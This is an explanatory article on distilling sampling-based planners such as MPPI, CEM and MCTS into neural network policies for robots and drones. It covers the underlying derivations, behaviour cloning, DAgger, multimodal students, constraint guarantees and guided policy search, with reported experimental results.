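# Distilling Sampling-Based Planners into Policies, and Where the Optimization Then Resides

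## Planning at every step and acting from a trained policy

A machine that has to act repeatedly, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can get its actions from a planner or a policy. At each decision, a planner generates candidate plans, predicts their results with a model, and chooses among them by score. A policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that maps the current state or an observation of it directly to an action or a distribution over actions. In distillation, engineers run the planner (the teacher), record what it chose in each situation, and train a network (the student) to reproduce those choices. The student is faster because it produces an action without generating or scoring candidates.

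Many of the teachers are sampling-based planners, which draw their candidates at random. They don't need derivatives of the model or the cost, so they work with simulators, with learned models, and with costs that jump, as when a vehicle leaves the road.

### One step of model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first action, then planning again from the new state. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to race a fifth-scale car, weighing about 22 kilograms, around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps. Their planner represents the car's state with seven numbers (two for position, then heading, roll, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) and controls the car through steering and throttle. Its model, fitted to thirty minutes of a human pilot's driving, predicts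 the state a moment later from the current state and an action. A cost function assigns each predicted trajectory a single number, with a large penalty for collisions.

1. The controller estimates the car's current state from its sensors.
2. It takes the plan left over from the previous step, a sequence of steering and throttle commands, and adds random noise to it many times over, which yields K candidate sequences.
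3. It rolls out each candidate: starting from the estimated state, it applies the model N times, once per command, to predict a trajectory.
4. It adds up the cost along each trajectory.
5. It combines the candidates into one new plan, in which the cheap ones have more influence.
6. It sends the first command to the motors, shifts the remaining commands forward by one place as the starting point for the next step, and begins again.

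The controller never executes most of each plan, but replanning corrects for model errors. Even if the model mispredicted the last skid, the next plan starts from where the sensors now place the car. Basing each new plan on the previous one saves samples, but after a violent disturbance the previous plan may be useless. Williams and colleagues therefore draw under one per cent of the candidates as noise around zero, independent of the previous plan.

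Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, gives the computation per decision as the number of candidates K times the horizon N times the computation for one model evaluation. With 1,200 candidates of 2.5 seconds each and 40 decisions a second, Williams and colleagues count about 4.8 million model evaluations every second, or 120,000 per decision. Because the candidates are independent, a graphics processor can roll them out in parallel, and the delay then grows mainly with N and the time one evaluation takes. On current hardware, an obstacle-avoidance controller included with the drone simulator *Crazyflow* (2026) evaluates 500,000 parallel rollouts fifty times a second, although the simulator's developers chose that number to demonstrate throughput and say that fewer rollouts can suffice.

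### Turning scores into a plan

Sampling planners differ mainly in how they combine the scored candidates. Random shooting keeps only the best-scoring one. According to Honda, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) takes an average instead. Write V for a candidate sequence, S(V) for its cost, and λ for a positive number, the temperature. MPPI gives each candidate the weight

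w(V) = exp(−S(V)/λ) / Σ exp(−S(V′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all K candidates V′, and the new plan is the weighted average of the candidates, command by command. Only differences in cost matter, because adding the same amount to every cost changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Suppose three candidates cost 1, 2 and 4. At λ = 1 they receive 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent of the weight. At λ = 0.25 the cheapest takes 98 per cent, and at λ = 10 the split is nearly even, at 38, 34 and 28.

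The average of several good plans can be a bad plan. For example, if some low-cost candidates pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average may run straight into it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of graduate lecture notes, therefore recommends simulating the averaged plan before executing it.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses a cutoff. It samples sequences from a Gaussian distribution, keeps an elite set of the cheapest (ten out of a hundred, in the example that *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) gives) and refits the Gaussian to the elite:

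new mean μ = average of V over the elite,
new covariance C = average of (V − μ)(V − μ)ᵀ over the elite.

CEM then samples from the refitted Gaussian and repeats. It weights all the elite sequences equally and ignores the rest, whereas MPPI weights every candidate on a continuous scale. Refitting also shrinks the covariance of the samples. Williams and colleagues found this a nuisance inside MPC, because the covariance collapses around a good trajectory and conditions then change, so they held it constant in their version of CEM. Lee suggests setting a minimum covariance. The two methods are also easy to combine. For example, the *Crazyflow* controller keeps the best 1% of its trajectories, as in CEM, and weights those exponentially, as in MPPI.

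Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is used for discrete choices, such as moves in chess or Go. It builds a tree in which nodes are positions and branches are moves. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have scored well or have rarely been tried. It then adds a new position, estimates its value, and uses that estimate to update every move along the path. When the search budget runs out, the planner typically plays the move it has visited most, and the visit counts form a distribution over moves.

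### The exponentially weighted prior

The exponential in MPPI is the solution of an optimization problem over distributions, one in which low cost competes with staying close to a starting point. The starting point is the prior p, the distribution from which a planner draws its candidates before scoring them. The planner may move to another distribution q that favours cheap sequences, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has moved:

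KL(q‖p) = the average, over V drawn from q, of log( q(V) / p(V) ).

The KL divergence of q from p is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives probability to anything that p rules out. Logarithms to base 2 give the divergence in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. In an example of Lee's, shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation gives a divergence of half a nat. The order of the distributions matters. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the divergence is 0.807 nats when p has variance 1 and q has variance 4, and 0.318 nats when the variances are swapped.

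Now let the planner pick the q that minimizes

J(q) = (average of S(V) under q) + λ · KL(q‖p).

The temperature λ sets the price of departing from the prior. The minimizing distribution is

q⋆(V) = p(V) · exp(−S(V)/λ) / Z,

where Z, the average of exp(−S(V)/λ) under p, makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best distribution is the prior multiplied by the exponential of minus cost over temperature, and normalized.

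The proof is short. By the definition of q⋆, the product p(V) · exp(−S(V)/λ) equals Z · q⋆(V). Therefore

S(V) + λ log( q(V)/p(V) ) = λ log( q(V)/q⋆(V) ) − λ log Z.

Averaging both sides over V drawn from q gives J(q) = λ · KL(q‖q⋆) − λ log Z. The last term does not depend on q. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q⋆, so q⋆ is the unique minimizer of J.

q⋆ concentrates on the lowest-cost sequences that the prior allows as λ approaches zero, and returns to the prior as λ grows without limit. In the earlier example of three candidates with costs 1, 2 and 4, suppose the prior gives each the same probability. At λ = 1, q⋆ gives them probabilities of 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent, which is 0.56 bits from the prior. Near λ = 0, almost all the probability is on the lowest-cost candidate, and the distance from the prior is close to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

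q⋆ is optimal for the cost and the prior together, so its mean can differ from the lowest-cost command. Lee works through a case with a single command v, a cost of (v − 1)², a standard normal prior, and λ = 1. The lowest-cost command is 1, but q⋆ is a normal distribution with mean 2/3 and variance 1/3, because the prior pulls the mean towards 0.

A planner can seldom sample from q⋆ directly. MPPI looks for the Gaussian of fixed spread closest to q⋆, which is the one with the same mean, and estimates that mean from its weighted samples. If the samples come from the prior, as in Honda's version, which centres the prior on the previous plan, the weights w(V) need no change. Williams and colleagues usually centre the prior on zero command but sample around the previous plan, so they multiply each unnormalized weight by the ratio of V's density under the prior to its density under the distribution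 it was sampled from.

The derivation does not require a Gaussian prior. Honda's survey includes controllers that use a previously trained policy as the prior, so a network can supply the factor p(V) while a planner supplies the exponential factor.

### Computation at run time and in training

A network that serves as the whole controller avoids the exponential factor at run time. Lee describes learning a policy as shifting computation from control time to training time, since each decision after training takes one evaluation of the network. For the car, this would replace 120,000 evaluations of the model, and the controller would not use the cost function. If the policy returns a distribution, the controller samples an action from it or takes its mean. The teacher still has to plan in many situations to provide the training targets, so the overall saving in computation depends on how often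 the student acts after training.

The planner can pursue a new goal as soon as someone changes its cost function. It can also plan from a state nobody anticipated, provided that the model is accurate there and the computation finishes before the control deadline. However, it is vulnerable to errors in the model, and may choose an action precisely because the model is wrong about it. A trained policy may fail when observations, contacts or dynamics differ substantially from those in its training.

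Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, calls this the contrast between direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer computes a good response to each situation as it arises. Given the state x, it looks for the V that minimizes S(V) from x. MPPI, CEM and MCTS all do this. Amortized optimization chooses the parameters φ of a function f in advance, to minimize the average error between f(x) and a known solution over a data set of situations and solutions. Afterwards it only evaluates f(x). The name comes from spreading the computation used in training over all the later uses.

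With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best plan under its model, while an amortized one converges on the best reproduction of its data, which is mediocre if the solutions in the data were. Many strong systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used trained networks to propose moves and evaluate positions inside a tree search.

### Selection inside control

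Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimization differently, into selection and control. A selection process can produce any option in its search space and gets feedback on each one it tries, and only its final output matters. Demski's examples include biological evolution and simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. A control process has one course of action, which it corrects as it goes, and every choice affects what is possible later. Heat-seeking missiles and thermostats are controllers. Demski presents these as clusters rather than a formal definition, and some cases belong to both. A chess program is a controller with respect to the game, where it cannot take back a move, but it selects each move by comparing many possible ones.

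MPC has the same structure, with selection nested inside control. Within one step of a fortieth of a second, the car's planner can simulate 1,200 futures, and the crashes among them do no damage. Across steps, the car follows a single real trajectory and cannot undo a slide into the barrier. Demski points out that the inner search can do only as well as its model allows, while the controller's quality depends on what happens in the world. If the model is inaccurate, a planner can therefore choose very well among its simulated futures and still drive badly.

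Distillation removes explicit selection from run time but keeps control, since the student still senses, acts and senses again, and so can correct drift. The comparison of candidates happened earlier, when the teacher produced the training targets and when the learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights, which Demski also counts as selection.

Demski borrows an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and measures optimization by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. A process that lands in the best 1/2ᵏ of the possibilities, relative to a stated baseline, has exerted k bits of optimization. Choosing the best of n independent samples from the baseline gives about log₂ n bits, so roughly 10 bits for the best of 1,200 and 19 for the best of 500,000. The prior is a natural baseline for a sampling planner. A controller only ever takes one path, so somebody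 has to stipulate what would have happened without it, and the number of bits depends on that choice.

A planner that keeps the best of 1,200 candidates applies about ten bits of optimization at every step, and its candidates and scores can be inspected. A policy trained from that planner may issue nearly the same commands without explicitly generating or scoring candidates, though training might conceivably have produced a search inside the network, which is called mesa-optimization. The optimization could then reside in the training that fixed the network's weights, in any planning that still runs alongside the network, or in a search the network itself carries out.

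## Training a network to copy a planner

The simplest form of distillation leaves the planner unchanged and trains a network by supervised learning to predict the planner's choices. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. When the planner is an MPC controller, control engineers call the result approximate MPC.

1. Run the planner from many starting points, usually in simulation, and record each state x along the way.
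2. Store the planner's answer for each recorded state. This can be the action u⋆(x) that it sent to the motors, or the distribution over actions that it had reached when planning stopped.
3. Adjust the network's weights φ by gradient descent until its output in each recorded state is close to the stored answer.

Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, built a data set of 55.5 million plans in this way for a robot arm with seven joints. To cover more than the planner's usual paths, they added noise to the actions the simulated arm carried out but stored the noise-free actions as the answers. They deleted the roughly 5 per cent of plans that ended too far from the target. Their planner follows derivatives of the cost instead of sampling, but the fitting step doesn't depend on how the planner finds its plans.

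### Two losses and what they discard

With squared error, training minimizes

L(φ) = average over recorded x of ‖f(x) − u⋆(x)‖²,

where f is the network. If the planner supplies a distribution π over actions and the network returns a distribution p, training can minimize the KL divergence between them instead:

L(φ) = average over recorded x of KL( π(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ).

Take a single command, and suppose that both distributions are normal. The planner's has mean m and standard deviation s, and the network's has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The divergence is then

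log(σ/s) + (s² + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²) − ½.

If engineers hold σ fixed, only the term (m − μ)²/(2σ²) changes during training, and the loss is again squared error up to a constant factor. If the network also sets σ, it has to match the planner's spread too. For example, a student with the same mean as the planner but a spread of 0.5 instead of 0.1 has a loss of 1.13 nats.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL loss to an MPPI planner that refits its spread as well as its mean. The paper reports that copying the planner's distribution is more efficient than copying actions sampled from it when the action space is large. This makes sense because a sampled action is only a noisy estimate of the mean, which the distribution gives directly.

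Both losses discard most of what the planner computed. The racing car's planner scores 1,200 candidates, but a training pair for squared error keeps only two numbers from them, steering and throttle, and omits how bad each rejected candidate would have been. The KL loss keeps a summary of where the good candidates lay, but not their costs. Because neither loss includes the cost function, an error towards a wall counts as much as an equally large error away from it. If the goal will change, it also has to be an input to the network from the start.

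The planned actions after the first are the easiest part to keep. Marquez Julbe and colleagues train their network on the whole sequence of 20 commands, even though the arm carries out only the first before the network runs again.

### When the planner has two good answers

Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead and occupies the positions from −0.5 to +0.5. The planner can pass it at −1 or at +1. The two routes cost the same, and because the planner samples at random, it picks each of them half the time from the same state. A network that outputs y in that state has an average squared error of

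½(y + 1)² + ½(y − 1)² = y² + 1.

The squared error is smallest at y = 0, in the middle of the obstacle. A safe student that always passes at +1 has an error of 2, twice that of the student that crashes, and collecting more data doesn't change this. The KL loss doesn't help if the network can only output a single normal distribution. The best fit to the planner's choices has mean 0 and variance 1, and an action sampled from it hits the obstacle about 38 per cent of the time.

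Unlike MPPI, which averages samples within a single decision, training averages the teacher's actions across decisions, so the student can fail even if every plan the teacher carried out was safe.

The arm used by Marquez Julbe and colleagues has a less obvious form of this problem. It has seven joints, more than the hand needs to reach a given position and orientation, so many joint configurations solve the same task, and the solver finds different ones depending on its initial guess. In simulation, over 8,750 random starts and goals, the MPC teacher brought the hand to within 20 millimetres and 5.7 degrees of the target in 93 per cent of runs. A student trained with squared error did so in 10 per cent. This student had 2.8 million weights, against 6.6 million in the more successful student described below, but the difference in size is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

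A student can avoid the averaging if its output can represent several separate answers. Engineers have three main ways to build one:

- A mixture density network returns several normal distributions with a weight for each. The engineer has to fix their number in advance.
- A network with several outputs can train on a winner-takes-all loss, which for each recorded answer mainly corrects whichever output is closest. With two outputs in the obstacle example, one settles near −1 and the other near +1.
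- A diffusion model trains on recorded plans to which engineers have added random noise, and learns to estimate the clean plan from the noisy one. At run time it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Different starting noise leads to different plans, so some pass on the left and others on the right.

Marquez Julbe and colleagues used a diffusion student with five denoising steps. In simulation it succeeded in 96 per cent of runs, slightly more than its MPC teacher, which they attribute to removing the teacher's failures from the data. On the real arm, the diffusion student succeeded in 93 per cent of runs, the MPC in 88 per cent and the squared-error student in 13 per cent. The MPC could replan only ten times a second on the arm, while the networks ran 250 times a second. The MPC was more precise in simulation, where its successful runs ended about half a millimetre from the target,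 compared with more than 5 millimetres for the diffusion student.

A student that has learned several solutions can switch between them from one step to the next, making the arm jerk back and forth. Marquez Julbe and colleagues could not run their diffusion student on hardware until they steered each new plan towards the previous command. *Generative Predictive Control* (Kurtz and Burdick, 2025) limits the same jitter in a related type of network by starting generation from the previous plan.

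The engineer can also remove the ambiguity from the teacher. In *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators*, Samuel and Verma (2026) distil an MPC controller for a simulated arm that combines motor-driven joints with air-filled origami bellows. The student receives a target position for the tip of the arm, but the MPC needs a complete target posture, and several postures put the tip in the same place. If the posture varied between demonstrations, identical student inputs would be paired with different MPC outputs. Samuel and Verma therefore compute the posture from the position deterministically, so the teacher's output is a function of the student's input.

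### How copying errors accumulate

A student that copies the teacher well in the recorded states can still fail when it acts, because its own actions determine which states come next. When driving, for example, a small steering error takes the car slightly off the teacher's path. The data contain few examples from there, so the next error is likely to be larger and take the car further away.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions, let each decision cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's, measured in the states that the teacher visits. Then

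J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε. After that mistake the student may be in states it was not trained on, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding this up over T steps gives a bound of T²ε on the extra cost. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the bound is 40, out of a possible 200. Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

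Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first student on the teacher's own trajectories.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the teacher in each of those states and add its answers to the data.
4. Train a new student on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

The student now trains on states that students actually reach. If it disagrees with the teacher with probability ε in the states that it visits itself, then

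J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare a controller that follows the student for t steps and then hands over to the teacher with one that hands over a step earlier. The two differ in a single action, so their costs differ by at most u, and only when student and teacher disagree. Summing over the T possible handover points gives uTε. With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this is 0.2, compared with 40 for plain imitation.

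The comparison makes DAgger look a little better than it is. The full theorem adds a constant that doesn't grow with T but could exceed 0.2. Its ε is the error of the best single policy over the states from all the rounds, which are more varied than the teacher's and may be harder to fit. The theorem also assumes a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex loss, which a neural network's loss generally isn't in its weights. And u is small only if the teacher can recover from a mistake. If one wrong action sends a car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 40.

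Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger with a planner as the teacher in *Super Mario Bros.* The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of each action, while the student received features of the screen image. Plain imitation did not improve with more data. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data contained no example of Mario standing right against one, and the student got stuck there. After 20 rounds of 5,000 data points each, the DAgger students travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of 4,200 to 4,300 for a complete stage.

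A planner suits DAgger because an engineer can query it in any state, including one it would never have reached. Human teachers have to judge the right action thousands of times for situations they are not controlling. A planner in simulation need not run in real time, so it can compute an action for every state the student visits, including those that lead to a crash. However, an MPC planner's output usually depends on its previous plan as well as on the state. The engineer therefore has to supply a starting plan for each state the student reached, or give the planner enough computation to do without one.

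Samuel and Verma's work on a two-segment arm shows how much it can matter which states the planner labels. A run succeeds if the tip stays within 10 millimetres of the goal for 20 consecutive steps of 5 milliseconds. They first trained a student on 3,200 successful episodes of the MPC. On states from the MPC's trajectories, the student's average error was only 0.09, with actions scaled from −1 to 1. When it controlled the arm, it succeeded in 55 per cent of runs and collided in 16 per cent, although the MPC never collided. One round of DAgger, with 1,000 episodes in which the student controlled the arm and the MPC labelled the states it visited, raised success to 90 per cent. A second round raised it to 94 per cent and removed the remaining collisions. On identical goals, the MPC succeeded in 95.0 per cent of runs and the student in 92.4. The student needs 0.18 milliseconds per decision,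 while the MPC can't finish within the 5-millisecond step.

With three segments, the students stopped improving after several rounds of DAgger. Most of the remaining failures were near-misses in a few regions of the goal space, where the network fitted the teacher's answers poorly. Another round spread over all goals made the student worse, but three rounds restricted to the difficult regions raised its success rate to 94 per cent, against 99.7 for the teacher. The student was also less robust to an unexpected load of 0.10 kilograms, which cut its success rate to 42 per cent but left the teacher's at 100. All of these results come from simulation.

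DAgger changes the states at which the planner is queried, but not the planner itself. Guided policy search instead adapts the planner to the student, and expert iteration feeds the student's proposals back into the planner.

### A teacher with a map and a student with a camera

In simulation, a planner can use information that no sensor on the real machine provides. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) used such a planner to train a quadrotor to fly through unfamiliar forests and ruins.

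Their teacher has the drone's exact state and a complete three-dimensional map of the obstacles. It plans one second ahead and describes each trajectory by three control points of a smooth curve, nine numbers in total. The cost is the squared distance from a reference path plus a collision term, with a weight of 1,000, that applies within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. The teacher samples trajectories with probability proportional to exp(−cost), which is the exponentially weighted distribution from the previous section with a temperature of 1 and a uniform prior. It uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random walk that accepts every change that lowers the cost and accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability exp(−Δ). For each decision, the teacher samples 50,000 trajectories, removes those that collide, and keeps the three with the lowest cost, which is far too slow for flight.

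The student receives a depth image from a stereo camera, estimates of the drone's velocity and orientation, and the desired direction. It returns three trajectories, each a list of ten positions over the next second, and a predicted collision cost for each. Training uses a winner-takes-all loss that gives the closest output a weight of 0.95 and the other two 0.025 each. In flight, the system chooses the trajectory that needs the least control effort among those whose predicted collision cost is within about 5 per cent of the lowest. A conventional MPC controller then tracks it. The network replaces 50,000 samples with three, but the system still makes a small explicit selection at run time.

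Loquercio and colleagues trained the student with DAgger in 850 simulated environments filled with trees or simple shapes. Early in training, the student would have crashed constantly, so it controlled the drone only while the drone was within a set distance of a collision-free path. Otherwise, the simulator steered the drone along that path. The distance started at zero and grew by 0.25 metres after every 30 environments, up to 6 metres. The final data set had about 90,000 samples.

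Loquercio and colleagues then ran 56 real flights without further training. In forests and snowy mountain terrain, the drone never crashed at average speeds of 3 and 5 metres per second. It succeeded in 8 of 10 flights at 7 metres per second and in 60 per cent at 10. In a simulated forest at 10 metres per second, it also succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, while a system that first builds a map and then plans in it never finished, although that system's developers had only demonstrated it at up to 3 metres per second. The network's advantage comes partly from faster computation. On the same desktop processor, it took 10.3 milliseconds to go from image to plan, while the mapping system took 65.2. Success dropped when Loquercio and colleagues replaced the network's three outputs with a single one, because the average of the teacher's trajectories often runs into an obstacle.

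Two places may look the same to the camera while the teacher's map shows a dead end behind the trees in only one of them. The teacher then gives different trajectories for the same student input, and the averaging problem returns. Loquercio and colleagues reduce this problem by planning only one second ahead, so that the teacher's trajectories depend mostly on obstacles in view. A teacher with a full map also never has to slow down to look around a corner, so the student gets no examples of doing so. At 10 metres per second, performance is also limited because the teacher itself often finds no collision-free trajectory among its samples.

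Recent systems keep the same division between expert and student. *PILOT* (2026) trains a drone on the plans of an expert with a full map, while the student receives a sequence of depth images. Its loss also penalizes breaking the drone's dynamic limits and passing too close to obstacles on the expert's map, which restores part of the cost function that plain copying discards. *An End-to-end Flight Control Network for High-speed UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2026) adds an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Loquercio and colleagues had suggested such cameras to reduce perception delay. Other systems use the planner only for initial training. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) first train the policy on trajectories from a global planner, then fine-tune it through a series of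 training environments.

### Why constraint guarantees do not survive copying

An MPC solver can treat a constraint, such as staying out of an obstacle, separately from the cost and accept only plans that satisfy the constraint at every predicted step. Sampling-based planners often use a large penalty instead, which is weaker, but they still simulate every candidate and can discard those that collide. A student that copies either of them does no such check. Its loss measures only the distance from the teacher's action, regardless of which side of the constraint the student's action falls on. This matters because good plans often run right along a constraint. The shortest path around an obstacle touches it, so even a tiny error toward the obstacle violates the constraint.

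Marquez Julbe and colleagues tested obstacle avoidance in simulation by placing a sphere of radius 20 centimetres in the arm's path. The MPC teacher avoided it in every run. With a penetration tolerance of 2 millimetres, the diffusion student avoided it in 88.5 per cent of runs and the squared-error student in 80.3 per cent. With a tolerance of 2 centimetres, the rates were 97.4 and 84.2 per cent.

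Some constraints are easy to build into the network. Samuel and Verma scale their student's outputs so that no command can exceed the limits on motor torque and air pressure, which works because these limits concern only the action. Whether the arm collides also depends on the state and on what happens next, so they could only count collisions. Their final three-segment student had none in 1,000 episodes, but a student that collided in 0.3 per cent of episodes would still have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result.

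If engineers could prove that the student always stays within some distance of the teacher, they could give the teacher a safety margin of that size and recover the guarantee, but proving this for every state is hard for a large network. They can also check the student's output while the system runs. Marquez Julbe and colleagues draw 100 plans from the diffusion student, discard those that collide in the model, and pick one of the rest at random. This raised compliance at the 2-millimetre tolerance from 88.5 to 95.1 per cent in simulation, and from 81 to 85 per cent on the real arm. The procedure takes 3.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 47.5 for solving the MPC problem on an ordinary processor. But the check needs the state and the obstacle's position, and it can't help when all 100 plans collide.

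That case calls for a fallback controller. At each step, the system simulates the student's plan and accepts it only if it satisfies every constraint and ends in a safe region, a set of states where a simple controller can hold the machine indefinitely without breaking a constraint. If the plan fails, the system follows the rest of the last accepted plan and then switches to the simple controller. As long as the first plan passes and the model is accurate, the system always has a checked plan to follow, so the guarantee comes from the check and the fallback rather than from the student. The student's quality affects only how well the machine does its task, because a poor student leaves it following old plans much of the time.

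Fallback schemes require known constraints, which a drone in an unmapped forest doesn't have. Loquercio and colleagues choose among three trajectories using predicted collision costs, but the same network predicts the costs and proposes the trajectories, so both can be wrong in the same situations.

Another option is to keep a small optimization at run time. In *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), the student is an MPC controller with a short horizon, and training adjusts its cost function so that it imitates a teacher that plans 25 steps ahead with perfect knowledge of the track. *Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to propose the sampling distribution and keeps one step of sampling and weighting at run time, partly to reduce constraint violations in conditions outside the training data.

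## Guided policy search: a planner constrained to stay close to the network

DAgger changes which states the teacher labels, but it still relies on the student being able to reproduce the teacher's actions. The student may be unable to do so because its network is too small to represent them, or because the teacher acts on something the student's sensors don't pick up, such as a dead end behind the trees. More data doesn't fix either problem.

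Guided policy search changes the network's training targets by penalizing the planner for departing from the network's current behaviour. This steers the planner towards good behaviour that the network can copy.

### A bridge that looks the same either way

Suppose a vehicle can cross a bridge or take a detour. The detour has a cost of 2. Crossing has a cost of 0 if the bridge is sound and 10 if it is weak, and half of all bridges are weak. The teacher observes the bridge's condition, so it crosses only sound bridges and has an average cost of 1. The student's camera shows the same image in both cases, so a student trained on the KL loss fits the teacher best by crossing half the time. Its average cost is 1 at sound bridges and 6 at weak ones, or 3.5 overall. Always taking the detour would lower the student's cost to 2, but it would fit the teacher less well under the KL loss.

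We now add λ · KL(q‖p) to the teacher's cost, where q is the teacher's distribution over the two actions at a given bridge and p is the student's. This is the objective J from the first section with the student as the prior, so the solution is again the prior times the exponential of minus cost over λ. With λ = 4 and a student that crosses half the time, the teacher crosses 62 per cent of sound bridges and 12 per cent of weak ones. The student, refitted to this teacher, crosses 37 per cent of the time and has an average cost of 3.1. Two more rounds lower its crossing rate to 28 and then 22 per cent, and the rate keeps falling towards zero, so in the limit both always take the detour. Both then have a cost of 2, instead of 1 for the teacher and 3.5 for the student.

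If λ is too low, the student and teacher still differ after the rounds settle. At λ = 1, the student crosses 42 per cent of the time and has a loss of about 3.3, while the teacher's loss is about 1.2. In this example, the two agree only when λ is above roughly 3.05, but in a real task nobody knows the threshold in advance.

The original teacher crosses or detours depending on whether the bridge is sound. The student's weights can't store that information, because it differs from one bridge to the next. They can store that the detour is better on average, with a cost of 2 against an average of 5 for crossing. The KL penalty pushes the teacher towards choosing the route that is better on average. This gives the teacher a higher cost than if it acted on the hidden variable at run time, but training can put more of the teacher's solution into the weights.

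### The constrained problem and one training cycle

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, write the problem as

minimize, over q and p, the average of S(τ) under q,
subject to q(u|x) = p(u|x) for every state x, action u and time step,

where τ is a trajectory of states and actions and S(τ) is its total cost. If the constraint holds exactly, this is the same as minimizing the network's own cost. Splitting the problem is useful because q can have a simple form that is easy to optimize, while p is a large network.

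Their q consists of local controllers, one for each starting situation, such as a particular position of a bottle. At time step t, a local controller draws the motor torques from a normal distribution with mean K x + k, where k is a stored command and K corrects for deviations in the state x. K, k and the covariance vary with t.

1. Run each local controller on the robot and record the states, torques and camera images.
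2. Fit a linear model of the dynamics to the recordings, separately for each time step.
3. Improve each controller under its model by minimizing the average of cost − y·u + λ · KL(q‖p). A limit on the KL divergence from the previous controller keeps the new one in the region where the fitted model is valid.
4. Train the network on the recorded images to output the controllers' torques, with y·u added to its loss.
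5. Update the multipliers: y ← y + αλ · (network's mean torque − controller's mean torque), where α is a step size of 0.1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few times, then return to step 1.

The multiplier y has one entry for each motor at each time step. If the network's torque is on average larger than the controller's, y rises. Larger torques are then penalized less in the controller's objective and more in the network's, which closes the gap. Levine and colleagues also double λ at time steps where the controller and network disagree more than average. They warn that raising λ too quickly forces the two to agree before the controller has been able to lower its cost.

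The loss in step 4 is a squared error weighted by the inverse of the controller's covariance. The optimization in step 3 produces a controller with little variance in directions where deviations would badly hurt task performance, so the loss weights the network's errors more heavily in those directions, which plain copying does not do.

### From simulated walkers to a robot with a camera

Levine and Koltun's *Guided Policy Search* (2013) used the planner mainly as a source of good examples. The planner was differential dynamic programming, which improves a trajectory using derivatives of the model and the cost. The network was first trained to copy samples from the planner's trajectories, then to increase an estimate of its own expected return, calculated by reweighting samples from other distributions. As *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013) points out,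 such an estimate is useless if every sample scores badly, so the method needs a source of good samples. The 2013 tasks were simulated swimming, hopping, walking and running. Levine and Koltun's *Learning Complex Neural Network Policies with Trajectory Optimization* (2014) alternated between fitting the policy to the trajectories and fitting the trajectories to the policy, and trained simulated walkers to cross uneven ground and recover from pushes.

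Levine and colleagues then applied the method to a real PR2, a two-armed research robot. Their network has 92,000 weights and converts a camera image and the arm's joint readings into torques for seven joints, 20 times a second. During training, the robot usually held the target object in its other gripper, so the local controllers could use the object's exact position, while the network had to estimate that position from the image. Each trial lasted five seconds.

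| Task | Training trials | Success, training positions | Success, new positions | Success, visual distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 156 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a block in a shape-sorting cube | 171 | 96.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 240 | 91.1% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 288 | 88.9% | 83.3% | 62.5% |

The trial counts do not include about 1,000 images that the robot collected to pretrain the vision layers. Each success rate is based on 12 to 60 attempts. The policies did poorly when the background changed drastically or clutter touched the object.

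These results show that a few hundred trials can be enough to train a large network, but they don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because none of the comparisons on the robot used a teacher that wasn't constrained to stay close to the student. The comparisons were about vision. For example, a network that first estimated the target's position and then acted on the estimate never succeeded with the cube.

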